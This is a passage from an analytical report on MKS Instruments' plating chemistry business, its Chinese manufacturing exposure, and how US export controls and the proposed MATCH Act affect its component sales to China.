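Whether customers can replace MKS's chemistry is less clear. Lee said in November 2026 that the "attach rate" of MKS's proprietary chemistry to its installed equipment was above 85%, meaning that more than 85% of the plating equipment MKS has installed uses MKS chemistry. This figure leaves out machines made by other companies, such as Schmid Group or Process Automation International, so it doesn't measure MKS's share of the chemistry market. It also suggests that up to 15% of MKS's equipment runs without its proprietary chemistry,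 so the machines probably don't require it. In its annual report, MKS says that most equipment customers "elect" to use the chemistry.

Customers probably stay mainly because they would have to qualify a new bath. A factory that changed the bath on a working line would have to retune the additives, plate test boards, check the vias for voids and perhaps get approval from the company that buys the boards. This might take less time than qualifying a new machine, but a factory making boards for AI servers would still risk losing good output.

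Edgeman reports that the gross margin on plating chemistry is well above MKS's company average, which was 47.7% in the third quarter of 2026. The margin would be high if customers found it hard to leave, but also if Atotech's recipes were simply better and customers gladly paid for them.

MKS names five competitors in chemistry: the American companies Element Solutions and Qnity Electronics, and the Japanese companies Uyemura, JCU and Okuno. When MKS announced the purchase of Atotech, it called the company a market leader in advanced electroplating but gave no market share, so it is hard to tell how much of the world's supply these competitors could take over. Still, a factory cut off from MKS would have several experienced suppliers to call. If the US government restricted MKS and its two American competitors, the Japanese ones would remain.

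The available evidence suggests that suddenly losing MKS's chemistry could stop a plating line sooner than losing its generators would stop an etch tool. But the board maker would probably recover more easily, because it can change the contents of the tank without redesigning the machine. The 2023 ransomware attack on MKS does not help test this comparison, because the plating business kept working.

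MKS itself depends on one or a few suppliers for certain metals, and it passes changes in the price of palladium on to its customers.

### Demand in 2026 and the Guangzhou plant

Chemistry revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026 after adjusting for exchange rates and palladium prices. MKS described this as the fastest growth in the history of the business. Most of the increase came from equipment already installed, so factories were using their existing lines more heavily.

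Sales of plating equipment rose even faster, by more than 75% from a year earlier. MKS expects them to exceed $300 million in 2026, up from less than $200 million in its best previous year. It has sold all its capacity through 2027 and has orders for delivery well into 2028. Each machine should bring in chemistry revenue for years, starting a few quarters after delivery. The backlog also suggests that some customers would rather wait for an MKS machine than buy a competitor's, unless competitors are just as busy.

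MKS is spending $25 million to expand its equipment plant in Guangzhou, in southern China, so that it can build more of them. In June, MKS (2026) said it aimed to finish in the fourth quarter of 2027. In November, Evertiq's *MKS expands Atotech plating equipment plant in Guangzhou* (2026), which draws on a later MKS press release, gave the third quarter. Edgeman reports the same date from the earnings call, where Lee added that the company would try to finish sooner. MKS seems to have brought the target forward by a quarter.

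The sources also differ on the added capacity. MKS predicted in June that the expansion would double the capacity of the Guangzhou site, while Edgeman writes that it will double the company's "overall capacity". Both can be true only if Guangzhou makes nearly all of MKS's plating equipment. Edgeman may have paraphrased loosely, but if the wording is accurate, MKS's plating equipment business relies on a single Chinese site.

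### Diversification or a deeper commitment to China

The purchase arguably protects MKS against the chip industry's sharp cycles. The semiconductor share of MKS's revenue fell from 62% in 2021 to 43% in 2025. Generator sales depend largely on whether chipmakers are buying new tools, while chemistry sales depend on how many circuit boards factories are making, which should change less abruptly. Atotech's coatings for cars and appliances also add customers who have little connection with chips.

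The protection has been imperfect. MKS wrote down Atotech in 2023, the same year its semiconductor revenue slumped. The AI boom has since tied the two businesses more closely. In the third quarter of 2026, electronics and packaging revenue, which includes chemistry for circuit boards, rose 43%, nearly as much as semiconductor revenue. MKS expects AI to account for about a quarter of its electronics and packaging revenue in 2026 and about a third in the fourth quarter. If spending on data centres fell, orders for generators and plating machines would probably fall together. Chemistry sales should hold up better, because factories would keep running many of their existing lines.

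The purchase also gave MKS more reason to stay on good terms with Beijing. MKS needed Chinese approval to buy Atotech, and it now relies on a plant in Guangzhou to meet demand for plating machines. According to Evertiq, that demand comes mainly from manufacturers in Greater China and Southeast Asia, particularly Thailand and Vietnam. A machine for a Thai factory may therefore come from Guangzhou, so trouble in China could delay deliveries to other countries.

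MKS is also investing in chemical production outside China. Evertiq's *MKS breaks ground on $40M chemical manufacturing plant in Thailand* (2025) reports that MKS is spending over $40 million, more than the Guangzhou expansion costs, on a plant near Bangkok intended to serve makers of circuit boards and chip packages in Southeast Asia. Both projects are small for a company with almost $4 billion in annual revenue, and they suggest that MKS is following its customers into Southeast Asia while keeping its base in China. Diversification better explains the Atotech purchase, which Lee justified by the recurring revenue and the fit with MKS's lasers, but the purchase also increased MKS's exposure to China.

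## China sales and how export controls reach a parts supplier

The US government has already stopped some of MKS's sales to China. Whether it can block the sale of a particular part depends on what the part is, who wants it, what they will use it for and where MKS made it.

### Sales to China

MKS assigns revenue to the country it ships to. By that measure, customers outside the United States accounted for 75% of its revenue in 2023, 78% in 2024 and 81% (about $3.2 billion) in 2025. MKS says much of this revenue comes from China, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Japan.

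This method misses parts that reach China inside other companies' machines. If MKS ships a generator to a toolmaker's plant in Singapore, and the toolmaker builds it into an etch tool for a factory in Shanghai, MKS records a sale to Singapore. The rising international share may therefore reflect where toolmakers assemble their machines as much as Chinese demand. Direct sales to China are also an imperfect guide, because they include plating chemistry for circuit boards, which the chip export controls mostly don't cover.

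### Product classification and the Iran case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most US export controls. It keeps the Commerce Control List, which sorts products by their technical characteristics. A product not on the list usually needs no export licence unless the buyer or intended use is restricted.

Pressure gauges have the clearest classification among MKS's chamber parts. Entry 2B230 on the export control list covers accurate absolute-pressure gauges made of certain corrosion-resistant materials, such as nickel alloys, because uranium enrichment plants can use them. Many capacitance manometers fit that description, so a gauge may need a licence for China even if the buyer makes older types of chips.

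The concern about enrichment has a precedent. In 2016 a federal court in Boston sentenced Sihai Cheng, a Chinese citizen, to nine years in prison for helping to send more than a thousand MKS gauges to Iran through China. His associates had obtained US export licences by naming false customers. The case shows that a government can require a licence and still fail to keep a part from a forbidden buyer, especially when the part is small and has many legitimate buyers.

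The classification of flow controllers and RF generators varies more by model. Entry 3B001, which covers advanced chipmaking machines, also covers components "specially designed" for them. A generator that MKS developed for one controlled etch tool could fall under that entry, while a general-purpose model might not be on the list. MKS lists product classification among the weaknesses its compliance reviews look for. It periodically finds breaches of trade rules and reports them to the authorities, and says none has yet materially harmed it.

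### Restricted uses and buyers

In October 2022 BIS introduced an end-use rule that affects MKS in two ways. One part requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knows it will help make advanced chips at a factory in China. Advanced chips include logic chips of the 14- and 16-nanometre generations or newer and NAND with at least 128 layers.

The other part, on toolmaking, originally covered any item under US jurisdiction that the seller knew was for developing or making listed chipmaking equipment, or parts for it, in China. In October 2023 BIS narrowed this to items on the Commerce Control List, so an unlisted generator no longer needed a licence merely because a Chinese company planned to build it into a tool. In December 2024 BIS added equipment categories, which extended the controls to more kinds of toolmaking.

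The Entity List closes much of the remaining gap. It names organisations that cannot receive items under US jurisdiction without a licence, and for most of them the requirement covers even products that are not on the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the toolmakers NAURA and Piotech in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that companies had asked the government to identify the factories and toolmakers of concern. Without names, an exporter has to work out for itself what a customer makes.

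A listed company can try to avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, sales to a majority-owned subsidiary of NAURA now need a licence even if the list does not name it. The suspension did not affect subsidiaries that BIS has listed by name.

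### Products made outside the United States

Because MKS has factories in 18 countries, many of its products never pass through the United States. Two rules can still put them under US jurisdiction.

The de minimis rule applies US export controls to a foreign-made product based on its share of controlled US content, meaning parts that would need a licence if shipped to the same destination separately. Suppose a company outside the United States builds a $1 million etch tool with $150,000 of such parts. The controlled share is 15%, below the 25% threshold that normally applies to China, so the rule does not cover the tool. The rule would cover it if the threshold were zero.

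A lower threshold makes a single part far more important. A controlled MKS generator worth $30,000 makes up 3% of the value of a $1 million tool. Under the 25% rule, it helps bring the tool under US authority only if the tool's controlled US parts together exceed $250,000. Under a zero threshold, the generator alone is enough. BIS already applies a zero threshold to some foreign chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for certain allied countries.

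The foreign direct product rules cover certain foreign-made items produced with US technology, software or equipment, even if the items contain no US parts. In December 2024, BIS extended them to more chipmaking equipment, including machines containing chips whose production required US technology. The rules apply only to particular combinations of product, destination, buyer and use. They cover a wider range of foreign-made items when a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is involved.

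### One generator, four sales

The effect of these rules is easiest to see by following the same RF generator to four different buyers.

If MKS sells a generator to Lam Research in the United States for an etch tool going to an advanced chip factory in China, MKS is making an ordinary domestic sale, and Lam needs the licence for the finished tool. If BIS refuses the licence, Lam loses the tool sale and MKS loses the generator order for it. Neither the order nor its loss would appear in MKS's sales to China.

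If MKS instead sells the generator directly to NAURA, it needs a licence because NAURA is on the Entity List. This applies whatever the generator's classification, and even if NAURA intends to use it in a tool for mature chips. The US government has the firmest control over this kind of sale.

The third buyer is a Chinese toolmaker that orders a generator made in Malaysia, where MKS planned to start ramping up a large new factory in the second half of 2026. If the generator contains more than 25% controlled US content, selling it to China falls under US jurisdiction. If it contains less, jurisdiction depends on whether a foreign direct product rule covers that model and buyer. Coverage would be much more likely if the buyer had a Footnote 5 mark, since modern generators contain chips. A toolmaker that is not on any list might be able to buy the generator without a US licence.

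MKS says it has suspended orders from listed Chinese customers "where those orders are subject to U.S. jurisdiction". This wording allows for lawful sales of some foreign-made products to the same customers, though MKS doesn't say whether it makes such sales. The share of its property, equipment and similar assets located abroad rose from 59% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. Products made abroad can still be subject to US controls under the de minimis and foreign direct product rules, which become more important as production moves.

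In the last case, an older Chinese factory orders the generator as a spare. MKS can ship it without a licence if the factory makes only mature chips, its owner is unlisted, and the generator's classification does not require a licence for China. MKS would need a licence to supply an otherwise identical factory owned by the listed chipmaker SMIC. The unlicensed sale is possible more because the US government has mostly chosen not to cut off mature production than because its legal power is limited.

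### What the controls have cost MKS

MKS estimates that the October 2022 export controls reduced its annual revenue by about $200–250 million, with most of the effect starting in 2023. The loss includes direct sales to China and sales of parts to toolmakers whose own sales fell. MKS's reported growth rates imply semiconductor revenue of about $1.5 billion in 2023, which might have been 13–17% higher without the controls.

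The export rules can explain at most about two-fifths of that year's nearly $600 million fall in semiconductor revenue. The estimate covers only the original rules, and MKS gives no comparable figure for the later listings of NAURA and Piotech. The company says it also lost orders from customers who supply listed companies.

MKS can lose sales to licensing delays even when BIS eventually approves the exports. The company reports that export licences have taken significantly longer to obtain since early 2025. A Chinese customer that needs a replacement generator this month may buy from a Japanese supplier instead of waiting for a licence that might not arrive.

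China has imposed controls of its own. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, which affected MKS directly and through its suppliers. In December 2024 it tightened the rules on gallium and germanium exports to the United States. In April 2025 it restricted several rare earths, including yttrium, which MKS describes as critical for making its lasers. China also claims authority over some foreign-made products that contain its rare earths, much as the United States does over products with American content.

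Beijing can also add foreign companies that cut off Chinese customers to its "unreliable entity list". If the US government orders MKS to stop a sale, it can't protect the company from Chinese retaliation. MKS would have much to lose from a listing because it makes plating machines in Guangzhou.

### The dispute over tighter component controls

In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended restricting the components that Chinese companies use to build their own chipmaking tools. The argument is that if the United States refuses to sell China an advanced etch tool but allows the sale of the tool's generator, gauges and valves, it helps Chinese toolmakers produce a replacement. Controls on parts also take effect earlier, before China has a finished machine to copy or move between factories.

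Companies that sell the parts worry that China will buy them elsewhere. MKS says some restricted customers have bought from non-US competitors even when the purchase was not restricted, and will probably continue to. It adds that many Asian customers prefer local suppliers, that laws increasingly require them to buy local products, and that the trade dispute has strengthened both tendencies. MKS has an interest in fewer controls, but its account is plausible because Japanese, Swiss and German companies sell similar parts.

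The same evidence also weakens the industry's case somewhat. If Chinese customers want to replace American suppliers whatever Washington does, allowing more sales may only delay the loss of their business. The case for continued sales is strongest where they would keep a Chinese customer from funding a local rival's development, and weakest where the customer buys American parts only until that rival is ready.

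Industry groups also often argue that lost sales mean less money for research. MKS spent $299 million on research in 2025, or 7.6% of revenue. At that rate, losing $200–250 million of revenue would cut its annual research budget by $15–19 million, which is too little to threaten the company's technical position by itself. Losing a customer for the life of a machine model could matter more.

Much of the disagreement is about whether allied countries would adopt the same controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports stricter rules, argues that American toolmakers face tougher restrictions than Dutch and Japanese ones, while China uses front companies to get around controls on named buyers. MKS makes a similar complaint about competitors whose governments do not restrict them. The two differ mainly on the remedy, since FDD Action wants equally strict rules for allied suppliers.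 Without allied cooperation, a zero de minimis threshold would give foreign toolmakers a strong reason to redesign their machines without MKS's parts.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would greatly broaden controls on components. It would direct the US government to seek matching controls from allies and to extend US rules to the products of allies that did not agree in time. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) both date from April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed in June, would add a similar text to the annual defence bill.

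| Provision | U.S. Senate bill | U.S. House of Representatives substitute | U.S. House of Representatives defence-bill amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF generators and matching networks | Not named | "Certain" models named for review | "Certain" models named for review |
| Deadline for new US rules | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension for talks with allies | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
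| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| US content that brings in a foreign product | Any | Any controlled content | Any controlled content |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

The House texts direct the agencies to assess whether certain RF generators and matching networks are "key chokepoint" equipment, rather than automatically banning every RF generator. If the agencies decide that a named item does not qualify, they must explain why to Congress. But the April substitute sets a minimum scope that includes subsystems and parts "incorporated into" chipmaking equipment that already faces a presumption of denial. This wording is ambiguous, and on a broad reading it would cover a generator simply because an advanced etch tool contains one.

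The Senate bill does not name RF generators, but its general test could cover them. A component meets the test if no "country of concern", a group that includes China, makes it to a standard comparable with the market leader's and in enough volume to meet 75% of demand from all such countries. Chinese companies' small share of their home market for RF power suggests that generators could well meet this test, though estimates of that share are uncertain.

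The bill's test for a chokepoint is whether China can make an equivalent part, so a generator could qualify even though Advanced Energy and Daihen sell good alternatives to MKS's. Both April texts also restrict sales to every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, whether or not BIS has put it on the Entity List.

This would change the third and fourth sales of the generator most. A Malaysian-made unit for an unlisted Chinese toolmaker would need a licence if it contained controlled US parts or chips made with US technology, and BIS would probably refuse. If the agencies classed the generator as chokepoint equipment, even a spare for an old Chinese-owned factory would face a presumption of denial. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls. The April texts also count repairs, calibration, software updates and remote advice as servicing, which matters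 to a company that maintains parts already in use.

The Act gained support during 2026 but also met resistance. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Banks' office, reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act and two bills on AI chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described China's objections. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the three bills, while conservative groups pressed House leaders to keep them in the final defence legislation.

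On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for adding the chip measures to the defence bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that congressional leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls, as in the Senate bill. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision from an outright ban to a requirement that companies get US permission.

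The MATCH Act was not law as of 5 December 2026. Faisal expected the defence bill's text within days but did not describe its wording on components. That wording will determine whether the Act covers MKS's generators directly or only the machines that contain them.
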